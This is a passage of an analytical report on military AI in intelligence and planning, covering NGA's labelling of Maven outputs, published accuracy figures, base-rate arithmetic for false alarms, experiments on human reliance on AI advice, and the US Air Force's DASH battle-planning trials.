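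Whitworth said in 2024 that an observation written for the archive was not the same as a label a machine could learn from, and that asking analysts for both took more of their time. The agency has since made it an objective to get better at converting observations into labels, according to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an overview on NGA's website.

Another weakness in the cycle is that if software directs analysts to images in which it has found something, they will correct its false alarms but rarely see what it missed. Suppose a model fails to detect launchers under a new type of netting. No one opens those images, so no one labels the launchers, and the next version of the model is trained without them. The agency could guard against this by having people examine a random sample of the images the software passed over, which would also let it estimate how much the software misses.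 Neither Baker nor Whitworth mentioned such a sample when describing the process.

Whitworth expected adversaries to interfere with the training data. He trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years' experience to recognise this quickly and recalibrate the model, and later called such people "coaches and mentors" to the models. This is a reasonable defence as long as the analysts see the output. If a product goes directly from the model to a commander, the commander is much less likely than an analyst to notice that something is wrong with the model.

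Machines and analysts can also share a task. When a reporter asked about the agency's work on Gaza, Whitworth mentioned a recurring product that had once taken about 600 hours of staff time. Computer vision and better archiving had cut this to about 200 hours, so the agency achieved most of the possible time savings without removing people from the process.

### The 2026 blueprint

Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, expects the pressure to grow. In testimony to Congress, Bredenkamp (2026) said the volume of data reaching the agency would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. In May 2026 she announced a "blueprint" for turning NGA into an "AI first organization". Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) quotes her as saying the agency would make it available very soon, but Baker still described it as forthcoming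 in mid-June. The blueprint would extend AI from collection and analysis to budgets and staffing. Baker thought the hardest part would be using AI to help senior officials compare the demands on the agency with its resources and decide which risks to accept.

Bredenkamp said that people would remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". This does not rule out machine-generated products, because a commander can be in the loop for a strike even if no analyst has examined the image it is based on.

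*Rear Adm. Michael Baker* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency now requires new recruits to demonstrate skill in AI and data management, and existing employees to take training in both. An earlier course, which the agency piloted in 2024, ends with a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. These measures should help the people who build and correct the models, but the training requirement does not cover most of the commanders who receive labelled products, because they work outside the agency.

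By August 2026 the agency had also set up a task force to evaluate the return on its AI investments and compare tools across the organisation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. An agency can calculate hours saved fairly easily, but it would have to check many finished products against what was on the ground to find out whether saving that time had reduced accuracy.

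### What is known about accuracy

NGA claims on its website that Maven has helped to improve its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The page gives no figures and does not identify the test, the objects or the people in the comparison. The claim could hold for aircraft on a runway in clear weather but not for vehicles under trees. Whitworth told the 2025 symposium that the best way to judge the year was by how quickly the agency ran inference. He said that delays had improved by 80 per cent, which does not show whether the models' results were accurate.

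The figure most often set against the agency's claim is much less flattering. Military Times wrote in 2026 that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The present tense is misleading, because Military Times attributes the data to a Bloomberg report from 2024. Other accounts of the same figures are narrower. According to the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, the comparison was for identifying a tank, and Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes the human analysts as working with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that has used Maven heavily. None of these accounts gives the number of images used or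 the method for counting false alarms.

An older figure of 60 per cent is easy to confuse with this one. A Defense One report from December 2017, reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017), described Maven's first trial on video from a small drone in the Middle East. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, the rate was about 80 per cent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives the 80 per cent figure. The 2017 and 2024 figures of 60 per cent come from different tasks, so their similarity does not show a lack of progress over those seven years.

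The 2024 figures are therefore dated. NGA has had time to retrain its models, which may now be far better, but it has published no newer result that outsiders could use instead. The drop in unfamiliar conditions is probably the more lasting finding, because it has appeared elsewhere. Manson's book, as *Point, click, destroy* summarises it, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Models also struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A commander moving into a new theatre should expect early detections to be worse than the published average.

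The agency has been accrediting models since 2024, and Whitworth expects accreditation for any model that supports a finding of "confirmed" or "probable" on a GEOINT system. By May 2025 it had accredited two, including one that NGA Maven uses. NGA (2024) says the process evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's development and testing. That should catch models that their developers tested badly, but a commander would still need to know how an accredited model performed in its tests.

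### Why most alarms can be false

Even with a precise accuracy figure, a commander would not know how far to trust a particular alarm. Suppose that one image in 1,000 contains a missile launcher, and that a detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the images without one. These figures are invented, and the real error rates of NGA's models are not public.

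In 100,000 images there are 100 with launchers, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false alarms. The total is 1,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 9 per cent, are real. Statisticians call the one-in-1,000 frequency the base rate, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the detector's two rates:

Share of alarms that are real = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

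This detector is good by most standards and classifies 99 per cent of the images correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the object is rare, however, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right for 99.9 per cent of the images and find no launchers. The detector would help an analyst because it reduces 100,000 images to 1,094 and keeps nearly all the launchers. But if the alarms went directly to a commander as finished reports, more than nine in ten would be wrong.

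The share of alarms that are real depends on where the detector is used. Around a known missile base, where perhaps one image in 20 shows a launcher, about 83 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. In the original area, if the detector found only 30 per cent of launchers in snow and raised as many false alarms as before, the share would fall to about 3 per cent. It would also miss 70 of the 100 launchers, and the commander would see no sign of this on the screen.

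Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for several overlapping sources before trusting an identification. In the example, if a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the same image, the chance of a real launcher would rise from 9 to about 90 per cent. This assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both were trained on the same labelled images.

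### What a reader could do with the label

The label gives a commander a reason to ask whether anyone has looked at the image. If the report of four vehicles in the earlier example were labelled as software analysis, the battalion commander could ask an analyst to check the image for decoys before moving the reserve. Without the label, he might assume that an analyst had already checked.

But a check takes time, and the words "machine-generated" do not help him decide whether to wait for it. To decide, he would need to know how often such alarms are real in that kind of area, when the satellite took the image, whether the model does badly in the prevailing conditions, and whether another source confirms the finding. Neither Whitworth nor the spokesperson said that the label includes any of these. The unreleased template may include some of them, and the date of the image may well appear elsewhere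 on the product. A more useful note, again invented, might read: "Software identified this launcher in an image taken at 06:10. No analyst has examined it. In tests over snow, one alarm in ten was real. No other source has confirmed the launcher."

The agency may already hold much of this information. Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency had set criteria for a "model card", developers' usual term for a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs. Software that can fill in the matrix could presumably add a line from the card.

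The label also has to stay with the detection it describes. NGA Maven's detections reach users through more than 35 tools belonging to the armed services and combatant commands. Whitworth described a template around a finished product, and it is unclear whether a single detection carries a similar label when it appears as a symbol on another system's map. If a staff officer copies the symbol for a launcher into a briefing slide, the commander may see it without the label.

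Whitworth hoped that the label would prompt readers to ask more questions, but Breaking Defense's report mentions no test of whether it does. Researchers could design one without much difficulty by giving officers a set of intelligence reports, some wrong, and showing the label to half the officers. If the label works, the officers who see it should ask for more checks on the wrong reports without losing much time on the right ones. If it makes them more suspicious of everything, they will reject good intelligence along with bad. Officers may also stop noticing the label once most reports carry it, so the researchers would need to repeat the test after several months of ordinary use.

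## Experiments on how people use machine advice

A label that prompts an officer to check a machine's report is useful only if the check improves the final answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have run hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI, mostly using civilian participants. People usually do better with AI advice than without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The results vary a great deal between tasks.

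### When a second look helps

A person and a machine achieve complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, when they are more accurate together than either is alone. Augmentation is a lower standard, which requires only that the person do better with the machine than without it. An officer can become much more accurate by using software and still be less accurate than the software alone.

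Suppose a program answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle in an image is a tank, and gets 900 right. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An officer reviews every answer and can overturn it. Each question has only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong answer always corrects it. The officer catches 40 per cent of the program's 100 errors, which adds 40 right answers, but also overturns 5 per cent of its 900 right answers, which takes away 45. The final score is 895, or 89.5 per cent, slightly worse than the program's 90 per cent without review. A second officer also catches 40 errors but overturns only 2 per cent of the right answers, losing 18, so the score rises to 92.2 per cent.

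If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, then:

Accuracy after review = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*

Review therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right, which means *w* must be below *c*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*. In the example, the limit is 0.4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4 per cent. The first officer got 40 of 85 changes right, and the second got 40 of 58 right. If the officer would score above 90 per cent without the program, the pair must also beat that higher score to count as complementary.

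As machines improve, officers can overturn fewer right answers before they do more harm than good. If a program is right 99 per cent of the time and an officer catches 40 per cent of its errors, overturning about four right answers in every thousand cancels the gain. Staying alert also gets harder. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

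An accuracy score counts every error equally, although commanders consider some errors worse than others. If the first officer's 40 catches were civilian trucks that the program had called tanks, and the 45 mistakes were tanks that the officer let go, many commanders would accept the lower score. The officer is worth having if the average error caught does at least an eighth more harm than the average error introduced. Checking this requires a count of both the errors caught and the errors introduced.

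### The average result and what lies behind it

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest conventional review of such experiments. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. By this measure, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

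Combining people and machines did the most harm in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options and the shortfall was 0.27. In creation tasks, where people produced something such as a text or an image, the combination came out ahead by 0.19. There were too few results from creation tasks to rule out a true effect of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Staff work includes both decision tasks, such as judging whether a shape is a launcher, and creation tasks, such as drafting an assessment with a language model.

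It mattered even more which partner was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Two of the experiments can be compared closely because they used the same set-up and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they overturned about four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. People who classified pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong. This fits the arithmetic, since people improve on the AI's answers only if the ones they change are mainly wrong.

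This casts doubt on the idea that a human check makes powerful software safe. Armed forces have the most reason to buy software for tasks it does better than their people, and on such tasks, people checking the software's answers have, on average, made them less accurate.

Most of the AI in the 2024 review was older technology, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, which writes text and makes images, with almost no overlap in studies. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The run dated October 2026 covers 420 papers, and people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of its 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Newer technology has therefore not removed the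 problem, at least in the published experiments.

The 2026 figures also have weaknesses. The researchers checked the automated process themselves, using only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models are probably older than those now in use. In both reviews, results varied so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor forecast for any particular headquarters.

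Professionals can show the same pattern. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical cases, giving 736 answers without a language model and 736 with one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model. Physicians took the model's advice 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They therefore made the wrong choice in about a third of each kind of disagreement.

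The physicians made nearly five times as many changes for the better as for the worse. If almost all of these changes followed the model's advice, the model alone would have been right roughly 85 per cent of the time. The physicians would then have gained a good deal from the advice but still done slightly worse than the model.

### Friend or foe

People can rely on a machine too little as well as too much. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting machine advice that deserves acceptance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) illustrates the opposite error with two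 accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people. The missiles' tracking and identification systems failed, and the units' established practice was to leave the automatic settings on.

Horowitz and Kahn used a simplified version of this task to test reliance on machine advice. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

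The researchers varied the source of the recommendation (an AI algorithm or a human analyst), how the source was described (extensively tested and trained, or still in testing) and whether the recommendation was right. This gave eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice.

People with some background in AI relied on its advice more than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand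 it.

Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing knowledge of AI, so the top of the curve is based on few people. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the recommendations. The results therefore do not depend on a model that has since become obsolete, but they cannot show how people respond to a present-day language model that generates arguments for its recommendations.

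In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The rates are about 8 and 18 per cent when counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups.

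Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the gap, though they do not claim to have shown it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely above chance. Someone who can recognise the aircraft needs advice less and is more likely to notice when it is bad. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation. But the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and adjusting for age or sex cannot remove that difference.

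The groups appeared to have similar levels of algorithm aversion. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe these rounds as ones in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the 516 they count for the cadets is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If the count covers all of those rounds, it treats cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice.

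Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. The description made little difference to the civilians. Paying attention to testing is a good habit in an officer, but it didn't help the cadets in this experiment because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice without regard to the description. It would help in practice only if the claims about testing were true.

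Evidence on serving officers, rather than West Point cadets, is mostly about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can work out how much each feature matters. The officers expressed more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to people and came under international oversight. According to Lushenko, senior British officers in another study drew on much the same considerations.

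In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members generally questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in a war against a near-equal opponent. This suggests they are not eager to defer to machines, but an officer who expresses caution in a survey may still approve whatever a machine recommends during a night shift. To find out, researchers would have to give serving officers advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it.

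### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Commanders also face choices that, unlike aircraft identification, have no right answer, so researchers can only compare what people and machines do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with a wargame about a US-China crisis near Taiwan. Its 214 players, in 48 teams, had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academic work on national security. They advised the president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon and then, after it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen, on what to do next. The researchers had three OpenAI language models simulate the same kinds of team in separate games.

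Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The results also do not show which model makes better decisions, because the wargame was designed to have no best answer and a model that matches human choices will match human errors too.

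The differences between the models and people are more informative. Lamparth and colleagues had each model write out a discussion between the members of its team, and found that the imaginary players agreed in "farcical harmony". Making the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's choices. Giving GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. A staff that rehearsed an argument with such a model would get little of what General Mattis gave Groen, a colleague who had seen something that didn't fit.

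The researchers told some of the expert human teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, people who judged well how far to rely on the weapon should have responded quite differently to the two descriptions.

Lamparth and colleagues had people and models play the wargame separately, so the results do not show what happens when experts consult a model during the crisis. Their advice to be cautious about AI-based strategy recommendations is based on how the models behaved when playing alone.

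### What the British researchers learned from analysts

After their controlled experiments disappointed them, Dstl's scientists studied analysts at work. They observed and spoke to intelligence specialists who were using both old systems and new AI, interviewed people at all levels and in organisations outside defence, and read widely about analysis and decision-making. Some analysts said that working with certain AI systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

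Dstl drew eight principles from this work, several of which concern what a team should do before it installs anything. The team should write down what it is trying to find out, how it will know whether the system is working, who produced each set of data and why, and what could make the whole process fail. It should map the existing computer systems, since new ones are often built on top of old ones in ways that nobody fully understands. It should also study how analysts reach their judgements, including the cues they look for and the points at which they have to decide. The analysts should help choose the measures of success.

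Other principles concern evaluation. Dstl recommends the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire on how demanding people find a task, which a team can use before it starts working with the AI and at intervals afterwards. It also wants systems to show how they reach their answers, and prefers trials with real users and messy problems to laboratory tests. It advises researchers to ask users for feedback after each trial and then try again.

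Dstl's July 2023 booklet, written for a general readership, gives sensible advice on introducing software, and much of it is inexpensive to follow. It is limited as evidence because it does not give the number of analysts, name the AI systems or report how often anyone was right. Its participants were professionals, unlike those in most of the experiments, but the interviews can only establish what analysts felt and noticed. An analyst who has become too reliant on a system may well describe it as easy to use. Dstl accepts that users may misjudge their own performance, and warns that people may report poorly on a tool so helpful that it bores them.

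Dstl's advice and the experiments differ on openness. Analysts may trust an open system more, as Dstl found, but not get better answers from it.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has funded a programme to build AI that can explain its output, believing that users need explanations to trust it appropriately. However, Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that explanations make people defer to a machine more without making the team more accurate. He reasons that people who know how to find the right answer do not need an explanation, and that others take it as a sign that the machine has been thorough.

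His argument leaves out people who could not have produced an answer but can check one. An officer who would never have connected three tanks with yesterday's air strike can still see that "low on ammunition" does not follow from it. An explanation helps this officer if it shows a step that is easy to check.

The measured results mostly support Ryseff's scepticism. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI to help predict incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, and some of them also received an analysis written by a language model. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. In the 2026 review, however, people gained more from AI that gave explanations than from AI that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, because experiments with explanations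 may differ from the others in other ways. The gains are also relative to people's own unaided work, so people who defer more to a machine that is better than they are will improve even if they never catch its mistakes.

The conflict may be partly due to whether people find out if they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on results. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination performed worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When they had both explanations and feedback, it performed better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so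 Berger and colleagues can report only a correlation.

If feedback on a machine's errors teaches people when to rely on it, this training suits some military tasks much better than others. Trainers can show an image analyst many old images and reveal which vehicles were decoys, so that the analyst learns where the detector goes wrong. They cannot do the same for assessments of an enemy commander's intentions, because the answer may arrive months later or never.

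A headquarters that wants to test whether explanations help people use its own software could borrow the design of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant saw eight answers from a language model, covering every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. With this design, the headquarters could check whether explanations lead people to accept more of the right answers without accepting more of the wrong ones, as useful explanations should.

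Links to sources may be worth testing separately. In the experiment with physicians, their judgements of whether a cited source supported the model's answer were strongly related to whether the answer was correct. Unlike an explanation from the same model, a source gives the reader something outside the model to check.

Confidence scores have helped no more than explanations. In the 2024 review, the scores made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. One reason could be that a score helps only if it is well calibrated, and the Air Force's experimental targeting system had a poorly calibrated score.

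Another common proposal is that people should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so the results cannot show whether it helps. It may well stop people from copying the machine. It may also make them cling to a first answer that the machine could have corrected, which might explain why cadets and civilians turned down some of the correct advice. The clearest benefit is to the organisation. If officers record their answers first and somebody later establishes the truth, a headquarters can count how many of the machine's errors they catch and how many of its correct answers they wrongly reject.

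The evidence that training helps is only suggestive. The cadets' results are encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to become cadets, so something other than training may explain the results. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance at first, if it takes people from knowing nothing to knowing a little. That would be a concern for a two-hour course like the one at Fort Leavenworth.

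Ryseff recommends practice instead of lectures. He wants troops to use prototype AI repeatedly in realistic exercises, so that they learn its strengths and weaknesses as they would a colleague's. His article presents no data, but Berger and colleagues found some support for the idea in three studies that had recorded every trial. Participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

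The remaining option is to divide the work, so that the person and the machine do different parts and neither reviews everything the other does. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance, and they produced a small gain that could have been chance. The 2026 review has more such cases, and in them the combination did better against people alone and against the better partner. As with explanations, the researchers regard this as a lead to test in controlled experiments.

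Ryseff applies the same idea to what developers should build. Software most easily learns to find badly hidden roadside bombs, which soldiers find anyway. Suppose, again with invented figures, that soldiers find 80 of 100 bombs. One model finds 70, all among those 80, so soldiers using it still find 80. Another finds only 10, but soldiers would have missed all of them, so the total rises to 90. A buyer who tested the two models without soldiers would choose the first.

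## The US Air Force trial of machine-made plans

The best-known military result on AI planning also comes from a trial that tested software separately from the people who would use it. In September 2025 the US Air Force had AI tools and military personnel draft courses of action for simulated battles. It judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. The people typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

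The experiment was the third in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force team behind it, directed by Colonel John Ohlund, is developing a network to connect air and space operations. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosts the runs in an unclassified building in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can take part easily. In each two-week run, developers build software for one battle management decision and operators try it out.

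### What the three runs measured

In April 2025, DASH 1 tested software that works out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in a given situation, from striking a target to resupplying a unit. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the service's own account, reports that American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software they decided seven times faster on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors at about the same rate. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, because the battle managers always used the software second.

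DASH 2, in July 2025, tested software that matched weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the software took less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone and was about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more reserved in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software took about eight seconds and produced ten plans, while people took 16 minutes and produced three. But he added that not all of the software's plans were viable. For instance, it might choose an infrared-guided weapon when the target was under cloud. His figures also give the software only about three times as many plans as people, and neither account explains how the plans were counted.

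Tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need more than 50 hours to read one company's output, so a person or a program has to discard most of the options before a commander sees them. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. By the usual definition that person is still in the loop, but they can choose only from the options the software ranked highly.

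The 97 per cent figure comes from DASH 3. Its software had to draft a full course of action, such as a bomber's route to a target and the refuelling, jamming and attacks on air defences it would require. Six companies and a team of the squadron's developers built tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. SIGNAL Media dates the run to December, but *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Nesbitt, 2025) includes a photograph of it under way on 24 September.

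Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the trial's conditions. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and had one hour for the problems. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself.

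Some later accounts swap two of the figures. Diena.lt, a Lithuanian news site relaying the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reported that the AI was 97 per cent faster and that 90 per cent of its proposals were acceptable. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force release by Henley, quotes Ohlund as saying that the software was "up to 90% faster" and that the best of it showed "97% viability and tactical validity". The mistake is easy to make because a cut from 19 minutes to 34 seconds would be 97 per cent and would fit the release's "under one minute".

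### How much the comparison can show

The 97 per cent figure is for one tool out of seven, while the 48 per cent figure is for human performance in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. If all seven tools produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each, the top score would be about 93 per cent on average through luck alone. The Air Force has not published the other six tools' rates or named the companies.

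Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the winning company had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into a form its software could use. The company did this work before the clock started. In a war, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the situation changed, so the time from a new report to a usable plan could be much longer than a minute.

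The Air Force deliberately made conditions hard for the human planners. Most had trained for air operations but had to plan across land, sea, space and cyberspace too. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers put them under time pressure and had them use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and performance data they knew. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the software retained all of it.

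The comparison was still fair in some respects. Staff officers in a real war will also be tired, hurried and outside their specialism at times, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them then. The software had no military education or experience to draw on either. But the result does not show how the tools would compare with an experienced team doing its usual work on its own systems, and a headquarters would need that comparison before replacing the team's methods.

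The Air Force has not said how many plans it scored. If it marked each plan as viable or not and then rounded the result, a figure of 97 per cent requires at least 29 plans. Even with so few, a gap of 49 points would be unlikely to arise by chance if the plans were independent. But several plans by one crew are not independent, because one misreading of the briefing could spoil all of them. It is also unclear whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

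Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output from the AI. Choosing a weapon that cannot see through cloud is a different kind of error, because the plan may be accurate in every detail but ignore a constraint. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, but SIGNAL Media, after interviewing the squadron's commander, called it a key focus. It is therefore uncertain how far the 97 per cent figure reflects the type of mistake seen in DASH 2.

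### Whether anyone tested the team

DASH 1 and DASH 2 compared people using software with people working alone. In DASH 3 the operators also worked with the tools, but the published figures compare the software's plans with human ones. The Air Force has not published a viability rate for plans that software drafted and people then corrected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators improved the best tool's plans. That tool produced so few unworkable plans that wrongly rejecting even a few workable ones would have cancelled the gain from catching the bad ones.

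First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions" and was a good starting point. Her estimate does not contradict the 97 per cent figure, because a workable plan can still need improvement, and she may have been using a different tool.

Drafting a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, got each right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors (0.97 to the power of 13, assuming the errors are independent). Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use.

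In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH linked the three functions from the earlier runs, using tools from different companies. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that airmen and members of the Space Force served as both operators and evaluators. A captain said that his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken. The official in charge at the Air Force's research laboratory reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans during the second week, but the release gives no viability rate. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Another DASH run that month collected data on operators' workload, but ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*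 gives no figures on the quality of its plans.

### Workable plans and good plans

According to the American defence publication War on the Rocks, "viable" in DASH 3 essentially meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. A plan to protect the drifting ship could pass this test by keeping two fighters overhead with a tanker to refuel them. It could still be a bad plan if the enemy expected it, or if it used the only fighters defending an airfield.

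American planners also expect that a course of action should be feasible within the limits of time, space and resources, suitable for achieving the objective, acceptable in its cost and risk, and distinguishable from the other options. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) included these four tests in the instructions for the experimental planner they describe in *COA-GPT*. They built it at the US Army's research laboratory with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in 2023.

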